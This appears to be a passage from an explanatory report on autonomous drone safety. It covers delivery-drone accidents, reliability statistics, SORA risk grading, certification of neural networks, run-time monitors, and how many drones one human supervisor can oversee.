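| 09:47 | An MK30 leaves on a delivery, at a planned height of about 60 metres |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane |
| 09:56 | Another MK30 leaves |
| 09:58 | It hits the same crane |
| About midday | Amazon's next scan is due |

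The crane operator estimated that the boom reached about 60 metres and that the drones struck it at 46 to 50 metres. Amazon relied on a twice-daily check for obstacles, and this one appeared half an hour after the morning check. The MK30 also has its own obstacle sensors, but the record contains no explanation of why they failed to prevent either collision.

The other mistake was made on the ground. According to the NTSB Reports entry for the later flight, that drone took off more than seven minutes after the data from the earlier one stopped. If Amazon had held all departures on a route as soon as a drone there stopped sending data, there would have been only one collision. AOPA, an association of private pilots, argued that the two crashes pointed to a systemic problem. On this evidence it was right, though it has an interest in keeping drones out of its members' way.

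Amazon's MK30 delivery drones have hit thin cables while leaving customers' homes. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed out of a back garden after a delivery, damaging its propellers and forcing it to make a contingent landing. Gil (2026), in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*, reports that on 20 November 2026 an MK30 taking off after a delivery near Detroit hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage and ended up tangled in power lines. Any changes Amazon made after Waco did not prevent this second cable strike, which the FAA is investigating.

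In between, an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, according to FLYING, and an Amazon drone crashed into a garden in Darlington, England, according to Fortune.

### Failures that had little to do with autonomy

Ireland's air accident investigators have looked into two accidents at Balbriggan, near Dublin, involving the same type of delivery drone. AAIU's *Unmanned Aircraft, GEN 3.8* (2024) covers a July 2022 flight on which a propeller blade came off and hit a man mowing a lawn, leaving a small cut on his head. The Irish Times' *Man injured by fallen drone propeller while mowing lawn, investigators say* (2024) reports that a bolt had broken from metal fatigue, and that the propeller's manufacturer said the operator, Manna, should not have been using that propeller in stacked pairs. Manna redesigned it. Better navigation software would not have prevented this mechanical failure.

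In June 2023, obstacle avoidance failed on a drone descending to make a delivery, and the drone hit a building. According to AAIU's *Final Report* (2026), the control system then ended the flight and released the parachute, and the drone came down on clear ground.

The following month, wind brought many of the 500 drones in a Melbourne light show down in the harbour. According to the Australian investigators' report, ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the ground software could show the wind speed but had no alarm for when it exceeded the drones' limit. The operator also had no system to ensure that its pilots could use all the software's features. It now requires two approved pilots at every show and sends up single drones to test the wind first, according to ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge,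 active alerting*. The manufacturer was considering adding an alarm. Without an alarm, wind monitoring can't rise above level 3 on the JARUS scale.

### Are human pilots safer?

These records don't show whether autonomous drones are more reliable than remotely piloted ones. Remote pilots also cause accidents. In September 2017, a man flying a DJI Phantom 4 near New York hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter. Plane & Pilot's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Black Hawk/Drone Collision* says he was 2.5 miles (4 km) away, had deliberately flown the drone out of sight, and didn't know that a temporary restriction banned drones from the area. Software with a map of restrictions could have blocked the flight, but only if the map was up to date, and the Tolleson crashes show how important that is.

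Calculating a crash rate requires counts of crashes and flights, and both are unreliable. Nobody reported Manna's 2022 accident to the Irish investigators, although the law required a report. The NTSB chose not to investigate the Waco cable strike. Hobby pilots who fly into a tree have little reason to tell anyone. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) contains 50 accounts sent in by operators of drones and piloted aircraft. They were chosen for their relevance, so they can't show how common any event is.

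News reports and investigators' records show that six Amazon drones hit something or crashed on delivery flights between October 2025 and November 2026. The public can't tell whether the company made closer to 10,000 deliveries in that time, which would mean about one accident in 1,700 deliveries, or closer to a million, which would mean about one in 170,000.

Even good counts would not be directly comparable. A delivery drone spends most of its flight in open air above a surveyed route, while a remotely piloted drone may spend its whole flight next to a bridge. Test flights deliberately push an aircraft towards failure, so Amazon's crashes in Oregon should not count towards its delivery record. And if a human supervisor notices a problem and orders a drone to land, the flight may be recorded as an autonomous success. Judging how well a drone flies unattended therefore requires counting those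 interventions too.

### What now runs unattended

The table shows where today's delivery fleets fall on the JARUS levels. These placements are unofficial judgements based on the accidents and systems described above.

| Function | Level | Conditions | Known weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise | 5 | Wind within limits, sound propellers and motors | A fatigued bolt; strong wind |
| Navigate | 4 | Planned route, trustworthy position and height | A software update that corrupts a sensor reading |
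| Avoid obstacles while cruising | 0 for new structures | Staff check the route often enough | Cranes that go up between checks |
| Avoid obstacles near the ground | 3 | Open gardens without overhead cables | Wires and nearby buildings |
| Avoid aircraft | 4 | Aircraft that broadcast their position, or that microphones can hear | Silent ones that the sensors miss |
| Manage energy | 4 | Short routes from a fixed base | Strong headwinds |
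| Handle faults | 5 | Clear ground below, and a fault the designers foresaw | A landing that meets another obstacle |
| Decide whether to fly | 1 | Staff who understand the weather display | Limits without an alarm |

The aircraft rates level 0 for new structures despite its obstacle sensors because, after Tolleson, an operator can't rely on those sensors alone to find a crane, so people have to scan the route. Near the ground, level 3 is generous if the supervisor is watching several drones and has only seconds to react to a cable. A racing drone could be rated level 5 for flying through gates on the track where it trained, but that rating would no longer apply if someone moved the gates.

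## How much evidence shows that a drone is safe unattended

Before letting a drone do a job unattended, a regulator normally wants more than a demonstration that it can do the job. The regulator wants a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular operation is safe enough. The argument has to cover future flights, in conditions that the demonstration may not have included. A company can demonstrate a tower inspection in an afternoon, but it would need decades of flying to show directly that such inspections kill fewer than one person per million flight hours.

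### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a drone fails r times per flight hour on average, and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it flies for n hours without failing is

e^(−rn)

If testers see no failures, they can rule out any rate that would have made such a clean record unlikely. For 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a chance of less than 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

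rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 300 failure-free hours, testers can be 95% confident only that the drone fails less than once in 100 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 hours is too little testing to establish that. To support a rate below one failure per million hours, they need three million failure-free hours, which would take 100 drones flying eight hours a day more than ten years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

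The rule also assumes a constant failure rate, but parts wear out. A hundred new drones can fly 3,000 hours in total, an average of 30 each, without revealing a bolt that breaks after 200 hours. It also assumes that failures are independent, but Amazon's two crashes in Oregon were not.

Software updates also weaken the claim, because hours flown before an update are evidence about the old software. If the 100-drone fleet received new flight software every month, it would fly each version for about 24,000 hours, enough to support a rate below one failure in 8,000 hours. To count the earlier hours, the manufacturer would have to show that the update couldn't affect safety.

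### Counting deaths instead of failures

Most failures of a small drone hurt nobody, so regulators can accept a higher failure rate where few people are underneath. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out version 2.5 of the main method for working out how much higher. The method's targets are fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and, in mostly uncontrolled airspace, fewer than one collision with a piloted aircraft per 10 million. JARUS chose them so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than piloted aviation does. SORA 2.5 is an accepted method in the EU under EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

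SORA gives each operation an assurance level from I to VI. The higher the level, the less often the operator may lose control of the drone. Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document from the register of Estonia's transport authority, puts the assumed rate at 10 to the power of minus the level, or less than once in 100 flight hours at level II. Meeting the target for deaths then requires that no more than one loss of control in 10,000 kills somebody:

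1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000

That is plausible for a 1 kg drone over farmland. It cuts the flying needed from three million hours to 300, but it depends on where people are. If a farm under the route holds a summer fair, the argument no longer works, even though the drone is as reliable as before.

### Grading the tower inspection

Suppose the tower drone has a top speed below 25 metres per second and flies low over small farms, in uncontrolled airspace far from any airport. SORA takes ten steps:

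1. **Describe the operation.** The operator maps where the drone will fly, adds a margin for when something goes wrong, and adds a buffer on the ground where it could fall.
2. **Grade the ground risk.** The drone is in the smallest size class. The most crowded part of the mapped area has fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, which gives class 3.
3. **Reduce it.** A drone this light shouldn't break through a roof, so people indoors are sheltered. The class falls to 2.
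4. **Grade the air risk, from a to d.** Class a is for airspace that piloted aircraft hardly ever use. Flying close to a tower might seem to qualify, but helicopters inspect the same line, so b is the sensible grade.
5. **Reduce it.** The operator could limit flights to certain hours or areas, but does neither here.
6. **Plan how to avoid aircraft.** Class b requires a basic means of detecting and avoiding them. JARUS expects low-flying drones mostly to descend fast, which is awkward above power lines.
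7. **Read off the level.** Ground class 2 and air class b give level II.
8. **Keep the drone inside its area.** The lowest of three standards is enough, provided that no crowd of 40,000 or more gathers within a kilometre and the surrounding area isn't extremely crowded.
9. **Meet the safety objectives.** There are 17, covering the operator, the crew, the aircraft and outside services.
10. **Put the evidence in one file** for the authority.

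Air risk determines the level for this flight. It would be level I in airspace with air risk class a, and level IV in moderately busy class c airspace.

At level II, the operator doesn't have to show the authority anything for six of the 17 objectives. Ten need low robustness, for which a declaration is usually enough, although the authority may ask to see the evidence. Only one, on operating procedures, needs medium robustness, which means submitting evidence such as test results. No objective needs high robustness, where an independent body checks the evidence, until level III. For example, an earlier edition of the detailed criteria, from JARUS (2019), requires evidence of the operator's competence in the form of a description of the organisation at low robustness, an outside audit before the first flight at medium, and repeated outside checks at high.

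The six objectives that drop out all concern the aircraft: its manufacturer, design standards, reliability, bad weather, and two kinds of protection against human error. *Guidelines for SAIL II application of SORA* (2025), from the European standards body EUROCAE, explains that safety at levels I and II comes mainly from planning. This makes sense when a pilot reads the weather and watches the flight. If the drone's software takes over those jobs, the evidence should shift to the software, but the level doesn't rise just because the pilot has gone. JARUS does point to extra guidance for novel or complex designs with very little operating experience, which would cover some unattended drones.

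Daniels (2023), in *JARUS External Consultation*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, called the draft of version 2.5 "a very poor standard" and an attempt to reduce safety engineering to a series of tables. That criticism is strongest for unattended flight, for the reason above. But a regulator that demanded three million test hours for a 1 kg drone over fields would stop the flights, and the inspections would go back to helicopter crews and climbers, who also have accidents.

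A more important gap for this job is that SORA counts deaths and leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment with the organisation responsible for it. A crash that blacked out a town without injuring anyone would not affect the grade, so the operator has to assess that risk with the owner of the power line.

### Proving reliability by flying

A manufacturer can support part of the case with test flights. *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methoology*, guidance from the UK's aviation regulator (the CAA), sets 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free test hours for levels I to IV respectively. These figures come from applying the rule of three to the loss-of-control rate at each level. The table applies them to the tower drone on other routes, with the air risk kept at class b.

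| Most crowded area under the route | Ground class, allowing for shelter | Level | Failure-free test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small farms, under 50 people per km² | 2 | II | 300 |
| Houses on large plots, under 500 | 3 | II | 300 |
| Suburb, under 5,000 | 4 | III | 3,000 |
| City centre, under 50,000 | 5 | IV | 30,000 |

The air risk often rises over a town as well, which could take the suburban flight straight to level IV. Even so, 100 drones flying eight hours a day could complete the 30,000 hours needed for that level in under six weeks. If the pattern continued, level VI would take three million hours, and the UK regulator considers the method infeasible above level V. EASA is more cautious and, in *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS*, accepts such tests for many design requirements only up to level III.

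The hours count only if the flights resemble the real job, and the flights must include the limits of the aircraft's design. An operator who relies on a manufacturer's tests must use the same procedures, training and maintenance. If the drone fails, the manufacturer has to find the cause, and a design change may require repeating some or all of the tests. Life limits for parts that wear are based on the drone with the most hours, because tests on a hundred new drones would not reveal a bolt that fails only after long use.

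Uneventful hours are also poor evidence about equipment that is used only in an emergency, so testers have to cause failures deliberately. The rule of three applies to these tests too, counting attempts instead of hours. To show that a parachute fails less than once in 100 uses, testers need about 300 successful deployments in a row.

An operator can also build up evidence in service. In the UK regulator's example, an operator starts at level II over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After flying 3,000 hours without losing control, it may get approval for areas with up to 5,000, provided the other conditions of the flight stay the same.

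The FAA has relied on flight tests to certify small drone designs, under what it calls durability and reliability criteria. FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020), a proposal for the Matternet M2 delivery drone, lists functions that the company would have to demonstrate by test, including regaining command after a lost link, powering every system on board, and letting the pilot safely break off a flight. For another delivery drone, the Wingcopter 198 US, the FAA (2022) had planned to base the testing on population density but based it on the aircraft's operating limitations instead.

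Matternet's M2 became the first non-military drone with a US type certificate, which approves a design, in September 2022. Matternet (2022) announced that the four-year evaluation "proves the safety and reliability" of the aircraft, but a finite test can't prove that much. Even 3,000 hours without a failure would be compatible with an average of one failure every 1,100 hours or so. The criteria also assumed that a pilot could break off the flight, so the certificate is weak evidence about how the M2 would perform without one.

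### Why trained networks are hard to certify

Flight testing is a poor way to show that software is safe, whether or not it includes a neural network. The UK regulator wants other evidence, such as tests that exercise the conditions behind each decision in the code, or model checking, in which a program searches every state that a simplified version of the software can reach.

These methods work best when engineers can write down what the software should do. For example, the drone might be required to turn for home when its charge falls to what the trip needs plus 20%. An engineer can find the code responsible and test it above and below that limit. Nobody can write a similar rule for recognising a person under the tower, because nobody knows how to define a person in pixels. Instead, the developer collects thousands of labelled pictures, and training adjusts the network until its answers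 match the labels. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) concludes that the older, requirements-based certification framework is therefore unsuitable for AI-based systems.

EASA's replacement, learning assurance, requires the developer to show that the data are correct and representative and that the training was sound. According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network will perform adequately on data outside its training samples.

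Suppose a network finds the person in all of 3,000 test pictures. By the rule of three, it misses fewer than one person in 1,000 in conditions like those in the pictures. If only 30 of the pictures were taken in snow, the limit for snow is one miss in ten. If none were taken in fog, the test provides no limit for fog. If the pictures are consecutive frames from a camera that takes 30 a second, they cover only 100 seconds and perhaps one person, so they are closer to a single test than to 3,000.

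The developer therefore has to define the operating conditions first, then collect enough data from every part of them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA makes these definitions central but gives developers no further guidance on writing them. It proposes a framework for doing so.

A network's errors can also affect a whole fleet at once, as a bad update can. If a network can't detect white overalls against snow, every drone using it could miss them on the first snowy day. A backup computer running the same network would protect against a broken chip but not against this error. A different network trained on the same pictures might not help either.

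### What Europe has proposed

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover AI that assists a person (level 1) and AI that works in a team with a person (level 2). They apply to networks that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data. EASA has left reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for later.

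Comments closed in March 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet responded to them in September, and a second proposal, which would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation, was still to come.

In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper that added reinforcement learning and a level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The paper is guidance, not law, and was open for comment until 12 August.

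The network that Zhang and colleagues flew through a forest learned by reinforcement, and flying it unattended would be advanced automation. The 2025 proposal covers neither, so the network's makers have a draft to work from but no finished European standard to meet. At SORA level II, an operator could still carry such a network as an extra, on a route that would be safe without it. Difficulty arises when the safety case depends on the network, as it would if the drone had to find its own way between buildings.

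### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Engineers can also leave the complex software unproven and limit the harm it can do. In run-time assurance, a small monitor program checks the aircraft's state many times a second. If the drone is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control from the complex software to a simple fallback, such as braking to a hover. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback. Zhang and colleagues' safety filter is similar, though it adjusts the network's commands instead of replacing them.

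A geofence, a boundary that the drone must not cross, suits this method well. The monitor has to act while the drone can still stop, so it needs the same stopping distance as for an obstacle, plus the largest expected position error, e:

vt + v²/(2a) + e

The monitor has to act 16 metres from the fence if the drone is flying at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking at 5 metres per second squared and an error of 3 metres. If a tailwind raises the drone's ground speed to 15 metres per second, the distance increases to 30 metres. A height limit works the same way and needs less room, because drones climb slowly.

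The monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the complex software would fly the drone across the fence once every ten hours, and the monitor fails to stop it one time in 1,000. The drone then crosses once in 10,000 hours. Showing that directly would take 30,000 flight hours without a crossing. Testing the monitor takes 3,000 trials without a failure, many of which engineers can run on a bench, plus enough flying to measure how often the monitor has to step in. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor and the software don't fail for the same reason.

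If the drone crosses the boundary anyway, JARUS expects the flight to end at once, and the crudest way to do this on a multirotor is to cut the motors. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at 10 metres per second at a height of 60 metres would land about 35 metres further on. SORA's simplest buffer is as wide as the drone's height above the ground, so 60 metres is enough in this case. At 25 metres per second, the drone would travel about 87 metres, and the same buffer might be too narrow.

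All this depends on an accurate position for the drone. If someone spoofs the satellite signal and shifts the position by half a metre per second, the error uses up the 3-metre allowance in six seconds. After a minute the drone could be 30 metres from its reported position, and could cross the fence without triggering the monitor. A faulty height sensor has the same effect. A height monitor that relied on the same lidar as the Amazon drones in Oregon would not have detected the fault, so a monitor needs a separate sensor.

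The monitor also needs a safe fallback to switch to, and a multirotor with a low battery may not have one, even if the monitor detects the problem. With a headwind of 5 metres per second on the way home from the tower, the illustrative drone without its extra computer needs 26% of its battery to get back with nothing left, or 46% to keep its reserve. At 20%, it would come down about 650 metres short. Hovering would only use up the remaining charge, and landing immediately could put the drone on the wires.

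The monitor therefore has to act while the drone can still get home. Updating that limit during the flight makes the monitor more complicated and harder to verify. If the wind strengthens after the drone has turned back, the calculation will be wrong even if the code is correct. The operator then needs places along the route where the drone can land without hurting anyone. These must be chosen before take-off and still be clear when the drone arrives.

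## From pilot to supervisor of several aircraft

Once a drone can fly its route and return by itself, its pilot has little to do on most flights, so companies give each pilot more drones to watch. A supervisor monitors one or more largely self-flying aircraft and gives only high-level commands, such as return or land. At Flytrex, which delivers food around Dallas, one supervisor watches up to ten drones at once, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Wing says its US pilots oversee many flights across whole service areas. Its drones plan their own routes, check their own health and report problems, so an individual flight needs no human input.

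When something goes wrong, a remote pilot is already watching the drone and holding the controls, but a supervisor may be watching a different drone and first has to find out what this one was doing.

### From alert to action

Suppose a helicopter approaches the tower drone while its operator is busy with another aircraft. The intervention has five steps:

1. **Notice.** An alert sounds and the operator looks at the right drone.
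2. **Understand.** The operator works out where the helicopter is heading and what the drone is doing.
3. **Decide.** The drone could descend, hold or turn back, but there are wires below it.
4. **Command.** The operator selects the drone and sends the instruction.
5. **The aircraft responds.** The command crosses the radio link, usually in a fraction of a second, and the drone starts to move.

The first four steps closely match the ones into which Sakakeeny and colleagues divide any flight function.

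*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a NASA study by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, timed these four steps together. The 15 participants were drone pilots, mostly with military experience, who had flown unmanned aircraft for an average of 1,700 hours. Each flew three 40-minute simulations, controlling one, three or five aircraft. The simulated aircraft were MQ-9 Reapers, which are far larger than small drones, and the pilots also had to talk to air traffic control.

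The researchers staged six conflicts with other aircraft in each simulation and measured the time from the alert to the pilot's first avoidance command. This time averaged 10 seconds for red alerts, which demanded immediate action, and 18 seconds for yellow ones. When two yellow alerts came at once for different aircraft, the pilots usually dealt first with the aircraft already on their main display and didn't send the other a command for about 30 seconds. Some pilots didn't notice the second conflict until its alert turned red.

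Taking manual control keeps a supervisor busy for longer. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) timed pilots supervising simulated building inspections. Flying one drone out of trouble took 33 seconds on average, and the researchers added 5 seconds for understanding the situation. Redrawing a drone's route took 51 seconds.

The table compares these times with how long a supervisor would have in events from this and earlier sections.

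| Event | Time available | Time a supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle appears 5 m ahead at 6.6 m/s | 0.8 s | About 10 s |
| The motors stop at 66 m, as in Oregon | 3.7 s | About 10 s, and no command would help |
| Red alert about another aircraft | Up to 25 s | 10 s |
| Yellow alert about another aircraft | 25 to 55 s | 18 s, or 30 s for the second of two |
| The tower drone has to start home into a strong headwind | About 3.5 minutes | 38 s, even with manual control |
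| A second drone is due to leave after the first hits the Tolleson crane | Over 7 minutes | About 18 s, if an alert reports the first crash |

For the two aircraft alerts, the available time ends when the other aircraft enters a protective buffer, so a late response doesn't necessarily mean a collision.

A supervisor can't react fast enough to protect a drone from trees, walls or wires. The pilots took 10 seconds to respond to a red alert, and in that time a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 100 metres. An ordinary pilot who is already steering by video begins a correction in about 0.35 seconds, so switching from steering to supervising makes the human response nearly 30 times slower.

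### Watching machines that rarely fail

These times also assume that the supervisor is alert, but it is hard to stay alert when nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional step that was twice as long as usual. They missed about 15% of these double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that.

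People also check automation less when it seems dependable. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when its reliability varied. A separate group with no other tasks detected failures well in both conditions, so the competing work mattered as well as trust in the system.

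Manual flying skills fade unevenly. For a 2014 paper, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising instrument failures without their usual automation. A drone supervisor might similarly lose the ability to understand a problem before the ability to fly by hand.

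Researchers expect the same problems with drones, although none of these people were flying them. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley summarised decades of research across many kinds of system. She said that as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of critical information and less able to take over.

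The pilots in the NASA simulation responded to single alerts about as quickly with five aircraft as with one. They did much worse at tasks that had no alert, such as moving an aircraft on after it had circled a target long enough.

| Result | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which another aircraft entered the buffer | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Average time off course after a conflict | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
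| Average extra time circling a finished target | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Average tasks completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Three failures are too few to show that the risk rises with the number of aircraft. Only one came from a slow response; in the other two, the pilot returned to course too soon. The loss of efficiency is much clearer. Going from three aircraft to five, a 67% increase, raised the number of completed tasks by only 36%, and the pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage.

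Xu and colleagues had six expert pilots, five of them licensed, each supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated small inspection drones in separate seven-minute sessions. The pilots wore headsets that displayed a miniature 3D model of a city centre. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped, why, and how many more were likely to stop within a minute.

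| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones' status, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Awareness fell most between 5 and 10 drones. This may be partly because the questions got harder, as pilots of larger fleets had more satellite-navigation faults to remember. The drop in output per drone at 15 drones is also partly a result of the test design, because the buildings had only 532 points to inspect, which limited the average to 35.5 per drone. The pilots' change of approach is more informative. With 5 drones they intervened to improve the routes, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and waited for problems.

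Both experiments kept people busy. The NASA pilots faced a conflict about every seven minutes, so their results are weak evidence of how someone would perform after watching safe deliveries for weeks.

A sudden change in fleet size can also cause trouble. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. Their accuracy dropped when a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before. After a small decrease in the number of drones, their workload tended to stay higher than if the number had been constant. The viewers were recruited from an online panel and the task was artificial, but a supervisor who takes over a colleague's whole fleet at once might have similar difficulty.

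### How many aircraft one person can watch

According to *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a paper on commanding several drones in plain language, the number of robots one person can handle depends on how long a robot can be left alone compared with how long it takes to service. This estimate is called fan-out:

fan-out = (time left alone + time to service) / time to service

If a drone can fly alone for 5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is

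(300 + 30) / 30 = 11

In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds. It could therefore be left alone for about 238 seconds, which gives

(238.2 + 24.8) / 24.8 = 10.6

They call this an upper bound and consider 5 to 10 drones more practical. A person at the fan-out limit never has a spare moment, and the formula works only if the drones need help one after another at perfect intervals.

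In practice, problems bunch together. The next table uses a standard queueing model with the same two averages, but the problems arise at random and vary in length.

| Drones | Chance that the supervisor is busy when a drone needs help | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 12 s |
| 10 | 75% | 46 s |
| 15 | 95% | 2 minutes |

Even this model assumes that the problems are unrelated. If a storm makes ten drones need manual control at once, at 38 seconds each, the last one waits nearly six minutes. The tower drone would use about 15% of its battery hovering for that long. With 50 drones, the last one waits about 31 minutes, which is as long as the tower drone can hover on its usable charge. If a network failure cuts off the whole fleet, the supervisor can't help any of the drones.

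Airspace restrictions can also affect many drones at once. NASA's *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* describes a simulation in which unplanned airspace closures forced several deliveries to reroute.

Regulators have approved very different numbers of drones per pilot. US small-drone rules allow one aircraft per person without a waiver, and the FAA has backed research on changing this, according to ASSURE (2021), a university research alliance. DroneXL (2026) reports that the FAA has let several police departments, including those of New York and San Francisco, have one pilot operate up to four Skydio X10 drones. The announcement didn't give the conditions. In Australia, one Wing pilot may oversee up to 50 drones in the air, according to Warwick in *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*. One Flytrex supervisor described handling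 ten drones, but the company's legal limit may be different.

The Australian ratio is plausible only if the drones rarely need help. With 50 drones and 38 seconds per intervention, the supervisor is busy all the time if each drone needs help once every 32 minutes. If a delivery flight lasts ten minutes, this rate means helping on about one flight in three. To keep the supervisor free 90% of the time, at most about one flight in 32 can need help.

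NASA researchers at Langley reached a more cautious view after testing displays for remote supervisors. According to Aerospace America, they believed that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. Their operators could deal with only one issue at a time. Researcher Michael Politowicz stressed that the right number of vehicles depends on what the operator has to do.

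That helps explain why one person might watch 50 delivery drones but struggle with five Reapers. The NASA pilots set each aircraft's course, timed its circling and spoke to controllers. According to Commercial UAV News, a NASA-sponsored working group found that workload depended mainly on communication requirements rather than the number of aircraft. Workload also depends on the phase of flight. Sakakeeny and colleagues give the example of one pilot whose four aircraft are taking off, cruising, taxiing and joining the traffic around an airfield, each in different airspace.

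The highest number comes from field studies in a US military research programme, cited in *GURU* (2026), in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. Measured workload repeatedly crossed a threshold for overload, so 100 is too many for a normal working limit.

### A safeguard or someone to blame

Supporters of a human override argue that people can handle situations that designers didn't foresee. They have a good case when there is time to act. The Flytrex supervisor brought a drone back safely after the wind rose seconds into its flight. In Tolleson, keeping the second drone on the ground would have taken no flying skill.

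Critics reply that a person who can't act in time serves only as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. At the National Academies workshop, the engineer Amy Pritchett said that current designs often make people responsible for outcomes they don't have the authority to control. One example is Amazon's test crash in February 2025, which investigators filed under pilot control although the drone had manoeuvred by itself.

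Critics of a mandatory override are right that it wouldn't help drones avoid obstacles, because a supervisor who needs 10 seconds to respond can't prevent a collision that is one second away. An override is useful for bad weather, low batteries, closed airspace and a fault that should ground the fleet, provided that someone gets an alert. When one problem affects 50 drones, the override is useful only if a single command can reach them all.

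A supervisor also needs to exercise judgment, not just have time to press a button. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US government statement that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgment. The same is true of a delivery supervisor who approves the fiftieth detour of the morning without looking at the map.

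Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an override, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the system's performance. Only indirect control can work in the last second before a collision. The people who designed, tested and approved the drone should therefore be mainly responsible for what happens in that second.

### Giving the supervisor a real chance

An alert must come early enough for the supervisor to become free and respond, and for the aircraft to act. With ten drones and the averages above, waiting for the supervisor and switching to manual control take 84 seconds before the flight home begins. A low-battery alert should come earlier than these averages suggest, because many waits will be longer.

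The NASA pilots wanted the display to switch automatically to the aircraft in danger, since finding it themselves took an extra two or three seconds. They also wanted it to suggest a manoeuvre that they could approve, and to use more distinct sounds when several aircraft were in conflict. A sound marking the end of a conflict would also help, because pilots who switched to another aircraft during an avoidance manoeuvre took longer to send the first one back on course.

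If each drone alerts its supervisor twice as often, one person can supervise only about half as many. Xu and colleagues recommend giving priority to combined emergencies, such as a low battery with a lost position fix. Their pilots also suggested grouping drones by building, so that a supervisor can check a few groups instead of 15 separate aircraft.

The hold, return and land commands cover most emergencies. They are quicker than flying a drone by hand, which leaves the rest of the fleet unwatched. A proposed US rule would also limit manual control, as the next section explains. The supervisor should be able to send each command to one drone, a group or the whole fleet. As with a lost link, none of the three is always safe, so the software should check the command against each drone's situation and warn the supervisor if it looks dangerous.

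A drone also needs a plan for when nobody answers. For example, it could hold for 20 seconds and then fly to a landing site chosen before take-off. About 70% of the NASA pilots said they would be comfortable with automatic avoidance for threats that required immediate action.

A fixed maximum is easy to enforce, but ten drones in calm air can need less attention than three in a gale, so the limit could depend on the workload instead. An operator could stop launching drones when two already need help, or when the wind approaches the drones' limit. A second supervisor could also take over some of the fleet, preferably a few drones at a time given what Hunt and colleagues found.

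A useful log records when an alert appeared, what the screen displayed, when the supervisor selected the drone and sent a command, and what the drone did next. The operator can then measure real interventions instead of relying on simulator averages. Staging an occasional fault during a quiet shift would test whether supervisors still notice problems and give them practice handling them. The log also helps investigators judge blame fairly. If the alert came only four seconds before a crash, retraining the supervisor won't prevent a similar crash.

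## What civil aviation rules require of the human

US law on small drones is still written for a pilot, not just a supervisor. Under Part 107, the small-drone rules in force since 2016, one certificated person is responsible for each flight. The proposed Part 108 rules would instead make the company that flies the drones responsible, and nobody involved would need a pilot certificate.

### A name for every flight

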